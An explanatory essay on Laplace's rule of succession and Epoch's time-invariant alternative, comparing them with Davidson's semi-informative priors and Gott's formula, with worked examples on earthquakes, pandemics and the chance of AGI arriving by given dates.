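# Epoch's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule and its use for forecasting AGI

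## Laplace's rule and why its answer depends on the unit of time

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event from a short record of past trials. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace first presented it in 1774. Forecasters use it most for events that have never happened, for example to estimate the chance that one will happen in the coming year when they know only how long it has failed to happen.

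Laplace's rule works on trials, such as coin tosses. Anyone who applies it to a stretch of history has to choose whether a trial is a year or a day, and the answer depends on that choice. In July 2022 Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, which proposes a replacement that gives the same answer in every unit. The post does not forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its arithmetic applies to AGI too. Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had already applied Laplace's original rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

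Forecasters wanted such a rule because they like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and for some of the events they care about most, that frequency is zero. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, built a model that started from Laplace's rule. He counted 69 years without a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, starting from 1953, which he took as the first year of Russian nuclear weapons. The rule then gives a 1/71 chance of an exchange in the next year, or about 0.12% in the next month. Sempere halved this figure, remarking that Laplace "tends to overestimate stuff", which brought it close to the 0.067% that the group got by pooling its members' judgments. Samotsvety (2024) used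 the rule again for one of several estimates of the chance of a solar storm as large as that of 1859, and got 11.3% per decade.

### The rule and where it comes from

The obvious way to estimate a chance is to divide the number of successes by the number of trials. With no successes this gives zero, however short the record. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, points out what follows for AGI: the chance of AGI next year would be zero simply because no earlier year produced it. Laplace's rule avoids this. After S successes in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

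(S + 1) / (n + 2).

For an event that has never happened, S is 0 and the chance is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as the number of failures grows but never reaches zero.

The derivation is short. Suppose that every trial succeeds with the same chance p, independently of the others, and that we do not know p. We need a prior, meaning a statement of what we believe about p before taking the observations into account. Laplace chose the uniform prior, on which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. We then observe S successes and n − S failures. A particular value of p would have produced that record with probability proportional to p^S (1 − p)^(n−S), so we multiply the weight on each value by this amount and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, our belief after taking the observations into account. The chance of success in the next trial is the average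 of p over the posterior:

∫ p^(S+1) (1 − p)^(n−S) dp ÷ ∫ p^S (1 − p)^(n−S) dp = (S + 1) / (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. (The last step uses a standard result: the integral of p^a (1 − p)^b over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!.)

The formula is easier to remember as the plain frequency we would have found if we had also watched two extra trials, one a success and the other a failure. Forecasters call these the virtual success and the virtual failure. Eric Neyman's *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession* shows where they come from without using integrals. Suppose we throw n + 2 points at random onto a circle and pick two of them at random, Z and P, as the virtual success and the virtual failure. The share of the circle covered by the arc running clockwise from Z to P is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it can stand for the unknown p. Each of the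 other n points is a trial, and it counts as a success if it lies on that arc. When S of them do, they cut the arc into S + 1 pieces, while all the points together cut the whole circle into n + 2. If we now throw one more point, the pieces will differ in length on any one throw, but averaged over all throws the new point is equally likely to land in each of them, so it is a success with chance (S + 1)/(n + 2).

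Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise every day. Adding the virtual success and the virtual failure gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. Critics have mocked this calculation ever since, somewhat unfairly. As Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. He meant his figure for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises, and the rule always assumes this kind of limited knowledge.

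A forecast usually covers more than one trial, so we have to chain the rule. Take an event that has failed to happen in n trials. The chance that the next trial fails too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does fail, we have n + 1 failures behind us, and the chance of yet another is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Each further failure makes us a little more confident of the next. Over m trials we multiply m such fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and we get

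chance of no success in the next m trials = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Raising the first fraction to the power m instead leaves out the updating after each trial and makes the event look too likely. A statistical bot on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site uses this shortcut for every question, and the error is small as long as the period ahead is short compared with the record. The shortcut also requires a unit of time. The bot treats history as a series of daily trials, while Sempere used yearly ones.

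### Two seismologists

Sevilla and Erdil use an invented example to show the problem. A seismograph in the region of Exampletopia has run for ten years without recording an earthquake. The local architects want to know whether the next ten years will also pass without one.

Ada, the chief seismologist, treats each decade as one trial. She has observed one trial, which failed, and wants to know the probability that the next will also fail. With n = 1 and m = 1, Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

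Byron, her assistant, counts in years. He has seen ten trials, all failures, and wants the chance of ten more:

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 19/20 × 20/21 = 11/21,

or about 52%. Had he taken the shortcut and raised 11/12 to the tenth power, he would have got 42%.

The two have made no mistake in applying the rule, and they have the same seismograph record in front of them. Yet Ada would tell the architects that the risk of an earthquake is 33%, and Byron would tell them 48%. Nor are these the only two answers on offer. Divide the decade into N equal periods and the chance of a second quiet decade becomes

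(N + 1) / (2N + 1).

Setting N to 1 gives Ada's answer and setting it to 10 gives Byron's. Counting in months (N = 120) gives 121/241, just over 50%, and the result approaches 1/2 as the periods get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil call the dependence on N absurd, because dividing the same ten years into shorter periods adds no information about earthquakes. Sevilla credits Anson Ho with pointing out the inconsistency to him.

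### A different prior for every unit

The two seismologists disagree before they look at the record, because their uniform priors express different beliefs about how often earthquakes happen in Exampletopia. Ada's prior is uniform over the chance of an earthquake in a decade, while Byron's is uniform over the chance in a year.

With no data at all, Ada and Byron give different chances that the first decade will be quiet. Ada treats the decade as a single trial, so her answer is 1/2. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials. He gives the first year a 1/2 chance of being quiet, the second year 2/3 if the first was quiet, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives 1/11. In general, dividing the decade into N periods gives a chance of 1/(N + 1).

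| Length of a trial | Trials per decade (N) | Chance of a quiet first decade, before any data | Chance of a quiet second decade, after a quiet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1 | 50% | 66.7% |
| Two years | 5 | 16.7% | 54.5% |
| One year | 10 | 9.1% | 52.4% |
| One month | 120 | 0.8% | 50.2% |

The virtual observations also explain why Ada and Byron disagree. Ada's virtual failure is a quiet decade, while Byron's is a quiet year. In effect, Ada starts with an imaginary record of one earthquake in twenty years, and Byron starts with one in two years. Byron therefore expects far more earthquakes from the start, and after ten quiet years he expects fewer than he did but still more than Ada.

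We can also express Ada's prior in Byron's unit, the year. Let p be the chance of an earthquake in a year, and assume that the years are independent. The chance of a quiet decade is then (1 − p)^10. Ada's prior treats every value of that quantity as equally likely, so the density of p is 10(1 − p)^9, which is highest near zero. This gives about a 9% chance of an earthquake in the first year, compared with Byron's 50%. A prior that is flat in one unit cannot be flat in another, so two people who assume nothing and use the uniform prior will get the same result only if they agree on a unit.

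The unit of time is not a problem for sunrises and coin tosses, because each sunrise or toss is a natural trial. Zabell quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who argued that the rule follows from its assumptions and that applying it is a mistake only when the case does not fit them. Earthquakes, wars and inventions fit them badly because they can happen at any moment.

Laplace's rule can give a poor estimate even when there is a natural trial. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of course notes on forecasting, discusses the chance that a US president resigns and reasonably treats each president as one trial. The uniform prior then gives a 50% chance that the first president would resign, which the chapter describes as too high. When the trials are units of time, the same 50% applies to the first unit, whatever length the forecaster picks, so a seismologist who counted in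 days would start with a 50% chance of an earthquake on the first day.

### Young records and old ones

The choice of unit distorts the answer most when there is little or no record to correct the prior. Davidson, for example, applies Laplace's rule to the start of AI research, which historians of the field usually date to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The rule gives an 83% chance of AGI within the first ten years of effort if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year, and 99% if it lasts one month.

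These percentages are 1 − 1/6, 1 − 1/11 and 1 − 1/121, where the fractions come from the third column of the table. Although the percentages are fairly close, the chance of a decade without AGI, which is what followed, falls from one in six to one in 121. Davidson objects that the percentages vary with the length of a trial, when nothing about research makes a year a better trial than a month. A second objection is that they are too high, because anyone at Dartmouth could have known that very ambitious projects seldom succeed in their first year. Davidson's remedy is to set the chance of early success from comparable projects instead of using the uniform prior.

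The choice of time unit matters less as the record without a success grows longer. The discussion under Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice*, which applies the rule to 206 mathematical conjectures, includes the example of a conjecture that has stood for twenty years. The chance of a solution in the next year is 4.5% when counting in years and 4.8% when counting in months. The unit mattered even less in Sempere's 2022 nuclear forecast. He counted 69 years, which gave a monthly chance of 0.118% before he halved it. Counting 828 months instead would have given 1/830, or 0.120%, a much smaller change than the halving. Davidson notes that, for a forecast made after decades of failed effort, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts two years or ten minutes.

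The chained formula shows why. Suppose we have watched for T years without a success, want to look t years ahead, and cut each year into k trials. The chance of no success is then

(kT + 1) / (k(T + t) + 1).

The unit of time affects the answer only through k, which would cancel out if not for the two 1s in the formula. The 1s make little difference when kT is large, but they can change the answer a lot when T is a few years and k is small. As the trials become shorter, the effect of the 1s vanishes and the formula approaches T/(T + t), which Sevilla and Erdil recommend for an event that has not yet been seen.

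## The case for a rule that needs no unit and no background knowledge

As trials get shorter, Laplace's rule converges to T/(T + t), but this doesn't explain why anyone should believe the answer. Sevilla and Erdil therefore drop trials and model time as continuous. They look for a prior that stays the same whether we measure time in years or months, so that a forecaster who knows only the event's record can use it.

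### From a constant rate to a forecast

The model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate, λ. If λ is 0.2 per year, we expect one event every five years on average. The chance that no event occurs in a period of length t is e^(−λt). A long period without events does not make the next one come sooner or later, so if we knew λ, we could ignore the past. The record matters only because we do not know λ, and a long period without events is evidence that it is low.

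We therefore need a prior on λ. Sevilla and Erdil suppose that we know only that λ is a positive number of events per unit of time, and they require a recipe for the prior that gives the same result in every unit. Let f(λ) be its density. Ada counts earthquakes per decade and Byron counts them per year, so a rate that Byron writes as λ is cλ for Ada, with c = 10. If Byron translates Ada's prior into his own unit, he gets the density c f(cλ), where the extra c appears because the same weight now covers a range ten times narrower. If he ignores Ada and applies the recipe directly in years, he gets f(λ). The two agree for every possible pair of units only if

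c f(cλ) = f(λ) for all c.

Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density has to be proportional to 1/λ.

This is the scale-invariant prior, which gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight. A rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per year, for example, gets the same weight as a rate between 1 and 10. There are infinitely many such ranges in both directions, toward zero and toward infinity, so the total weight is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper, but it is still usable if updating on the observations gives a posterior with finite total weight.

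Suppose we observe S events in a period T. A rate λ produces that record with probability proportional to λ^S e^(−λT). Multiplying by 1/λ gives a posterior proportional to λ^(S−1) e^(−λT), known as the Gamma distribution with parameters S and T. Its mean is S/T, the plain frequency. To get the chance of no events in a further time t, we average e^(−λt) over this posterior:

∫ e^(−λt) × [T^S / Γ(S)] λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (1 + t/T)^(−S),

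where the integral runs over all positive rates. (Γ(S) is (S − 1)! for whole numbers, and the bracket makes the posterior weights add up to 1.) Time enters the result only through the ratio t/T, so the unit cancels.

### When nothing has happened yet

If S is 0, the formula gives a chance of 1 that nothing will happen, however short the record and however long the period ahead. A record with no events is evidence against high rates, but even a very long one is no evidence against a rate that is low enough. The infinite weight on rates near zero therefore remains and outweighs the weight on all other rates. Unfortunately, forecasters most need a rule when predicting a first occurrence.

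Sevilla and Erdil offer two fixes. Eric Neyman suggested the first, which is to go back to Laplace's rule and use its limit as the trials get shorter, T/(T + t).

The second repair borrows from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have printed the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. Sevilla and Erdil keep only the programs that print k zeros and then ones forever, where a zero stands for a moment without the event. Each program is then just the number k, written in a binary code that also marks where the number ends. In a standard code of this kind, k takes about twice as many bits as it has binary digits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so k gets a weight of about 1/k². After N zeros, we discard every program with k below N, and the chance of at least fN more zeros is

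∫ dx/x² from (1 + f)N to infinity ÷ ∫ dx/x² from N to infinity = 1/(1 + f).

Substituting f = t/T gives T/(T + t) again. The calculation assumes that the event will happen eventually, since it leaves out the program that prints zeros forever. That program would otherwise gain weight for as long as the event failed to happen. Sevilla and Erdil note that all rules of succession share this assumption.

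They treat the agreement between the two repairs as a reason to trust the result, but it is a weak reason because the second answer depends on the code. A more compact code, which writes the length of k in binary too, gives k a weight of roughly 1/(k (log k)²). The chance of fN more zeros is then about log N / log((1 + f)N), which approaches 1 as N grows and so brings back the useless certainty they were trying to avoid.

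### Which events to count

The repair creates a new problem. T/(T + t) is (1 + t/T)^(−1), which is also what the original formula gives for S = 1. A seismologist who had just recorded a first earthquake would make the same forecast as one who had recorded none. To restore the difference, Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success in every case, which raises the exponent from S to S + 1. They then make an exception for records that begin with an event:

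| Events observed (S) | How the observation period was chosen | Chance of no event in a further time t |
|---|---|---|
| None | | (1 + t/T)^(−1) |
| One or more | Fixed independently of the events | (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)) |
| One or more | Starts at the first known event | (1 + t/T)^(−S) |

The exception covers a common situation. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, the earliest being the Antonine Plague of the second century, and we may not know how much further back the records are good enough to show another. The natural choice is therefore to start the observation period at the Antonine Plague. That period was certain to contain at least one pandemic, whatever the true rate, so the first one is no evidence about the rate. This leaves two pandemics to count, plus the virtual one. If the period runs from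 AD 165 to 2022, the chance of another such pandemic within the next century is 14.6%. Counting the first one as well would give 18.9%.

For a fixed period, Laplace's rule also approaches the time-invariant rule as the trials get shorter, whether or not the event has occurred. Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* shows this with a coin that landed heads four times in the past year. The chance of a week without heads is 90.7% with weekly tosses, 90.8% with daily tosses and 90.9% with a toss every minute. The time-invariant rule gives (1 + 1/52)^(−5), which is also 90.9%.

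### Many priors are free of units

The demand for a unit-free rule does not lead to this table on its own. Take a prior proportional to λ^(k−1), where k is any positive number. The posterior after S events is proportional to λ^(S+k−1) e^(−λT), and the same integral as before gives

chance of no event in a further time t = (1 + t/T)^(−(S+k)).

Only the ratio t/T appears here too, so for every k the forecast doesn't depend on the unit of time. Changing the unit multiplies such a prior by a constant, which cancels when we normalize the posterior. Sevilla and Erdil's condition picks out 1/λ (k = 0) only because it rules out this constant, even though the constant doesn't affect the forecast.

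The number k acts as a count of virtual successes, and when the event has never happened it decides the forecast. For Exampletopia, with one quiet decade behind us and one decade to predict, the possibilities include:

| Prior on the rate | k | Chance of a second quiet decade |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/λ (scale-invariant) | 0 | 100% |
| Proportional to 1/√λ (Jeffreys) | 1/2 | 71% |
| Flat | 1 | 50% |
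| Proportional to λ | 2 | 25% |

The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a general method for choosing priors that give consistent results when we describe the same process by a different parameter, such as the average wait instead of the rate. For a Poisson process it gives k = 1/2. If no events have occurred in time T, the probability of none in the next t is then the square root of T/(T + t). This is a reasonable choice, and it lowers the estimated probability of an earthquake in the next decade from 50% to 29%, a bigger difference than the one between Ada's answer and Byron's.

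Sevilla and Erdil's recommendations correspond to k = 1, a flat prior on the rate. We can reach them directly, without going through 1/λ and adding a virtual success afterwards. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long a web service will last, does this for something that has survived so far. It starts from a prior proportional to e^(−wλ), which favors low rates, and finds that the chance of surviving a further time t is

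(T + w) / (T + w + t).

The quantity w has the same effect as extra time already survived. Setting w to zero makes the prior flat and gives T/(T + t).

Neyman's limit is the same calculation in another form. As the trials shrink, a uniform prior over the chance of an event in each trial becomes a flat prior over the rate. This prior gives a rate between 9 and 10 per year as much weight as one between 0 and 1, and it puts infinitely more weight above any given rate than below it, although the note calls it the prior of "maximum ignorance". Someone who held it before seeing any data would expect the event almost at once. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely. They also say that Davidson, who mostly uses one virtual success for convenience, should justify that number more rigorously, but the same criticism applies to their own rule.

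### Earthquakes in Chile

The choice of k noticeably changes the result in the post's main worked example, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. The post dates from July 2022, so the forecast period is about 7.5 years.

They first suppose we know only that the latest such earthquake was in September 2015, which they round to seven years earlier. The observation period starts with the only event, so the exponent is 1. The chance of no further earthquake is 7/14.5, or 48%.

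Next they use the last three, from February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015. In whole years, the gaps are four years, one year and the seven years since. A rate λ produces this sequence with probability proportional to

λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−λ) × e^(−7λ) = λ² e^(−12λ).

The likelihood has only two factors of λ because the 2010 earthquake marks the start of the record and does not count. Multiplying by the scale-invariant prior, 1/λ, gives λe^(−12λ), and the chance of no earthquake is (12/19.5)², which the post gives as 37.8%.

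This calculation doesn't follow Epoch's own table, which gives an exponent of 3 for three events and a period that starts at the first. The result would then be (12/19.5)³, or about 23%. The calculation leaves out the virtual success that Epoch recommends adding in all cases. Epoch attributes the gap between its 37.8% and the 24% from Laplace's rule with months as the unit to the large weight that the scale-invariant prior puts on low rates. That explanation is correct for that prior, but the gap almost disappears under the rule Epoch recommends.

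| Earthquakes used | Scale-invariant prior, no virtual success | The post's table of recommendations | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | No usable answer | 48% | 49% (in months) |
| Last three | 38% | 23% | 24% (in months) |
| Last fourteen, since 1906 | 44% | 42% | 40% (in years) |

*Chance of no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile in the 7.5 years to 2030.*

Epoch suggests that its rule and Laplace's should give similar results once there are three or more events. That holds here for the rule in Epoch's table, but with three earthquakes it does not hold for the version Epoch calculated. With fourteen earthquakes, the prior matters little. How far back we look matters more. Under the recommended rule, the chance of a quiet period is 23% using the record since 2010 and 42% using the record since 1906.

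### Gott's formula

Readers commenting on the post noticed that T/(T + t) matches a formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993 for predicting how long things last. Gott got the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's history, in which case it had between 2⅔ and 24 years left. It came down 20 years later. In general, Gott's formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will continue for at least Y times its present age. If we set Y to t/T and treat the absence of an event as the thing that lasts, we get the time-invariant rule.

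The match suggests a justification for the virtual success. Under the scale-invariant prior on the rate, the weight on a total wait of length D is proportional to 1/D. If we are equally likely to be at any point in that wait, the probability density at our present point is also 1/D. The product is proportional to 1/D², which leads to Gott's formula. Sevilla and Erdil mention in a footnote that adding a success has the same effect as this kind of update on the observer's position in time.

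Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that the update is a mistake. The chance of finding something in progress at a random moment is proportional to its duration D, which exactly cancels the second 1/D. Once we know how old something is, we therefore discard all the shorter durations and keep our prior for the rest. Gott's formula then follows only if the prior was proportional to 1/D². Sevilla and Erdil used this weighting in their Solomonoff argument, and a flat prior on the rate also implies it. If Caves is right, the observer's position gives no independent support to the virtual success.

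Caves also shows how badly the formula can do when we know something about the subject. It would give a woman at her fiftieth birthday party an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott two-to-one odds on what Gott's formula treats as an even chance. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had since died and that he would have won every bet. He still considers the formula the best choice when we cannot identify any time scale for the thing in question, but he thinks that for most human institutions and creations we can.

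### Choosing a time scale on purpose

The statistician Jonas Moss proposed a different way to make Laplace's rule consistent, which Sevilla and Erdil discuss in an appendix. The forecaster picks a natural unit for the event, uses the uniform prior there, and converts that prior whenever the calculation calls for another unit. In continuous time, if the natural unit has length M, a uniform prior over the chance of a quiet period of that length is the same as a prior on the rate proportional to e^(−Mλ). This is the prior from the note on survival times, with w equal to M, so for an event that has never happened the chance of a further quiet time t is

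(T + M) / (T + M + t).

Setting M to ten years gives Ada's 2/3, and setting it to one year gives Byron's 11/21. M is a definite length of time, so if we convert all the times into days, we convert M too, and either answer stays the same. Moss's method therefore also removes the inconsistency, but the forecaster has to choose a value for M. It should be the period over which they would consider the event as likely as not before seeing any data. A seismologist who set M to a century would put the chance of a second quiet decade in Exampletopia at 110/120, or 92%. The time-invariant rule sets M to zero and gives 50%.

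### A quick rule and its limits

Sevilla and Erdil find Moss's and Davidson's approaches reasonable but object that both require the forecaster to make complex choices. They see speed as the main advantage of their own rule, because a forecaster can count the events, divide one period by another and have a base rate without choosing a natural unit or researching comparable cases. They recommend it as a rule of thumb and as a replacement for Laplace's rule, which has most of the same weaknesses.

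The rule has a weakness when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. Suppose the seismograph in Exampletopia had been running for only a month and had recorded no earthquakes. The rule would put the chance of no earthquake in the next decade at 1/121, so one month of data would leave us 99% sure of an earthquake within ten years. Epoch says the rule is not appropriate in such cases.

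They also warn that the rule will make the event look too likely when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait. It is safe to use only once the record is long enough to outweigh the virtual success. When the record is too short, they advise building the background knowledge into the prior, as Davidson does, and accept that this works better in practice than a rule that ignores it.

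## The case for starting from how hard the task looked

Applying the formula T/(T + t) to AGI requires only a start date and a forecast period. The 64 years from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the following 16 years, up to 2036, is 16/80, or 20%. Sevilla and Erdil never made this calculation. Davidson made the equivalent calculation using Laplace's rule with yearly trials and got 1 − 65/81, or 19.8%. With a record this long, removing the unit of time changes the answer by a quarter of a percentage point.

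By December 2026 the observation period was about 70.5 years, assuming nothing built so far meets Davidson's definition of AGI. The time-invariant rule then gives a 1.4% chance of AGI within a year and 12% within ten years. The probability reaches 50% around 2097, because the rule's median further wait always equals the time already waited.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson thinks a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 is too high, whatever the unit. Under Laplace's rule, the chance is low only because 64 years of research have failed. The rule doesn't account for how ambitious the project already looked in 1956. Its 50% chance of success in the first year is too high, and this still inflates the 2036 estimate somewhat, because a lower starting figure would lower every later one.

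The time-invariant rule is even more optimistic at the start. When T is zero, it makes success certain in any period, however short. In the summer of 1957, with one year of failure on record, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the next year and a 91% chance within ten. Sevilla and Erdil warn against forecasting much further ahead than the record goes back, which rules out the ten-year forecast but not the one-year forecast.

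The objection also applies outside AI. Davidson imagines someone who reasons that because a new building has stood for a month, it will probably stand for about another month. This reasoning fails because we already know that most buildings last far longer. He has since made the same point with the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, which Laplace's rule would have given an even chance of collapsing in its first year.

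His remedy keeps Laplace's method and changes the prior. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (γ + n/α).

Here 1/γ is the first-trial probability, the chance of success before any failure has been seen, and α is the number of virtual successes. The formula is still a simple frequency. The forecaster starts with αγ virtual observations, of which α are successes, so the initial share of successes is 1/γ. After n real failures the share is α/(αγ + n), and dividing top and bottom by α gives the formula. Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2 and α is 1.

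Each term in the denominator is a separate reason for doubt. γ measures how hard the task looked beforehand, and n/α measures what we have learned from failing at it. If γ is 300 and α is 1, the yearly chance starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/364 after 64 years of failure. It would take 300 years of failure to fall to half its starting value.

### Four comparisons

The forecast now depends on γ. Davidson sets it by asking what first-trial probability would suit each of four reference classes, which are groups of projects or events that resemble AGI in some respect. He treats one year of sustained research as a trial.

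He thinks the most informative class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. He uses this class to derive an optimistic estimate of 1/50, which gives about even odds of success within 50 years, and a conservative one of 1/300, which gives a 25% chance within a century. He finds it hard to justify anything below 1/3000, because that would imply about a 3% chance of success in a century of serious effort.

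Another class serves as a check on the method. Scientific fields were pursuing several transformative technologies in 2020, and if each had a high first-trial probability, we would have to expect an implausible number of them to arrive every decade. This suggests an upper limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a similar limit. If there have been two such transformations, and the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the first-trial probability of AGI should be below 1/130. Finally, the research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has better data than the others, but Davidson finds it the least informative because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

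He combines the four by judgment and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The central value depends heavily on how he adjusts the first class. Without adjustment, its median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He goes lower because the list contains only successes and AGI may be harder than the projects on it, which are good reasons but don't determine the size of the adjustment.

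With one virtual success and a 1956 start, the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, 4.2% for 1/300 and 1.5% for 1/1000. The highest of these is less than half what the time-invariant rule gives.

### One formula for both rules

The two rules differ by a single number. With one virtual success, the number of virtual failures is β = γ − 1. After n real failures, the next trial fails with probability (β + n)/(β + n + 1), the one after that with probability (β + n + 1)/(β + n + 2), and so on. As with Laplace's rule, the product over m trials simplifies to (β + n)/(β + n + m).

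Now let B be the length of time that the virtual failures represent, and cut each year into k trials. The three quantities become kB, kT and kt. The k cancels, so the chance of success within a further time t is

t / (B + T + t).

This holds for trials of any length, as long as we adjust the first-trial probability to keep B the same. That is easy to do, because B is the time within which the forecaster would initially have given the task an even chance of success. For a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, B is 299 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%, as Davidson found. Setting B to zero gives the time-invariant rule.

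Jonas Moss's proposal leads to the same formula, with his natural unit M in place of B. Davidson adds a way to choose the length of that unit. Virtual years of failure count the same as real ones in the formula, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to using the time-invariant rule as though AI research had begun in 1657.

| First-trial probability (per year) | B, in years | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI within ten years, seen from December 2026 | Even odds by about |
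|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (time-invariant rule) | 0 | 20% | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2196 |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2396 |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3096 |

*Chance of AGI with one virtual success and a 1956 start date.*

The top row shows the upper limit. Davidson notes that 64 years of failure cap the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%, however easy the task looked at first. In the lower rows, those failures reduce the estimate only slightly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the first 16 years of research was 5.1%, and 64 years without AGI have only reduced the chance for the next 16 to 4.2%. Someone who thinks AGI very unlikely by 2036 therefore can't rely on the argument that researchers have been trying for a long time. In this model, an estimate of 1% or 2% requires believing that the task looked extremely hard before anyone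 tried it.

The start date matters less for the same reason. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. This raises the time-invariant figure for 2036 from 20% to 44%, but with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the chance rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. At the opposite extreme, he considers starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally would reduce the chance to 0.2%, but he thinks ancient years should count for less because technology advanced slowly. After weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, he gets the equivalent of 139 to 220 extra years of failure and a chance of about 3%.

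### The same formula in 2013

Davidson had considered the time-invariant rule for events not yet seen, under the name of the Pareto distribution, a year before Sevilla and Erdil published it. The Pareto distribution describes quantities that have a minimum value and a long tail of much larger ones. The chance that such a quantity exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the minimum and the exponent a controls how quickly the tail thins out. If the quantity is the total wait for AGI, the minimum is the time already waited, T, and a is 1, then the chance of waiting at least a further time t is T/(T + t), as in the time-invariant rule.

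Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with applying a Pareto distribution to AGI in 2013, and points out that their distribution is the continuous limit of Laplace's rule. Eric Neyman later suggested the same limit to Sevilla and Erdil.

Davidson rejects the time-invariant rule near the start date because its distribution looks the same at every scale. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the second year after one failed year, and the same chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 failed ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these chances are 0.3% and 8.4%, which is much easier to believe. We learn almost nothing from one failed year of a project that we already expected to take generations.

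Davidson accepts the Pareto distribution once the task has taken much longer than anyone expected and the failures have become the main reason for doubt. In the formula, this happens when T is much larger than B. For a short forecast period, the chance under Davidson's rule is about T/(B + T) times the chance under the time-invariant rule. With B at 299 years, that fraction was 18% in 2020. It will reach a half around 2255 and 90% around 4650. The two rules give similar chances much sooner when B is small. Davidson's example is Christianity. He thinks the best evidence that it will last is that it has already lasted 2,000 years.

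So the time-invariant rule would suit AGI in 2020 only if B were small compared with 64 years, meaning that AGI had looked likely within a few years when research began. A forecaster who applies T/(T + t) to AGI sets B to zero, and so makes an assumption about how hard the task looked.

Sevilla and Erdil are partly right to object that Davidson's method is too complex for quick use, since his four reference classes require a lot of judgment. But a forecaster in a hurry can skip them and name a plausible B. Even a rough guess of a century would be better than zero for a project as ambitious as AGI.

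### How much to learn from each failure

The number of virtual successes, α, represents how sure the forecaster is about how hard the task is. A high α means confidence in the first-trial probability, so failures change the forecast slowly. A low α suits a task that we expect to be either easy or extremely hard, because a few failures are then enough to rule out "easy". Sevilla and Erdil want Davidson to justify the choice of α more rigorously.

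Davidson chooses α by looking at the updates it produces. Suppose that the first-trial probability is 1/100. With α at 0.1, fifty years of failure would cut the yearly chance to 1/600, which he finds far too large a change, since fifty failures are not surprising at odds of 1/100. With α at 10, a whole century of failure would cut it only to 1/110, which he finds too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. This is an appeal to intuition, so the complaint is fair, but α has little effect on his result:

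| Virtual successes (α) | First-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, with yearly trials and a 1956 start date.*

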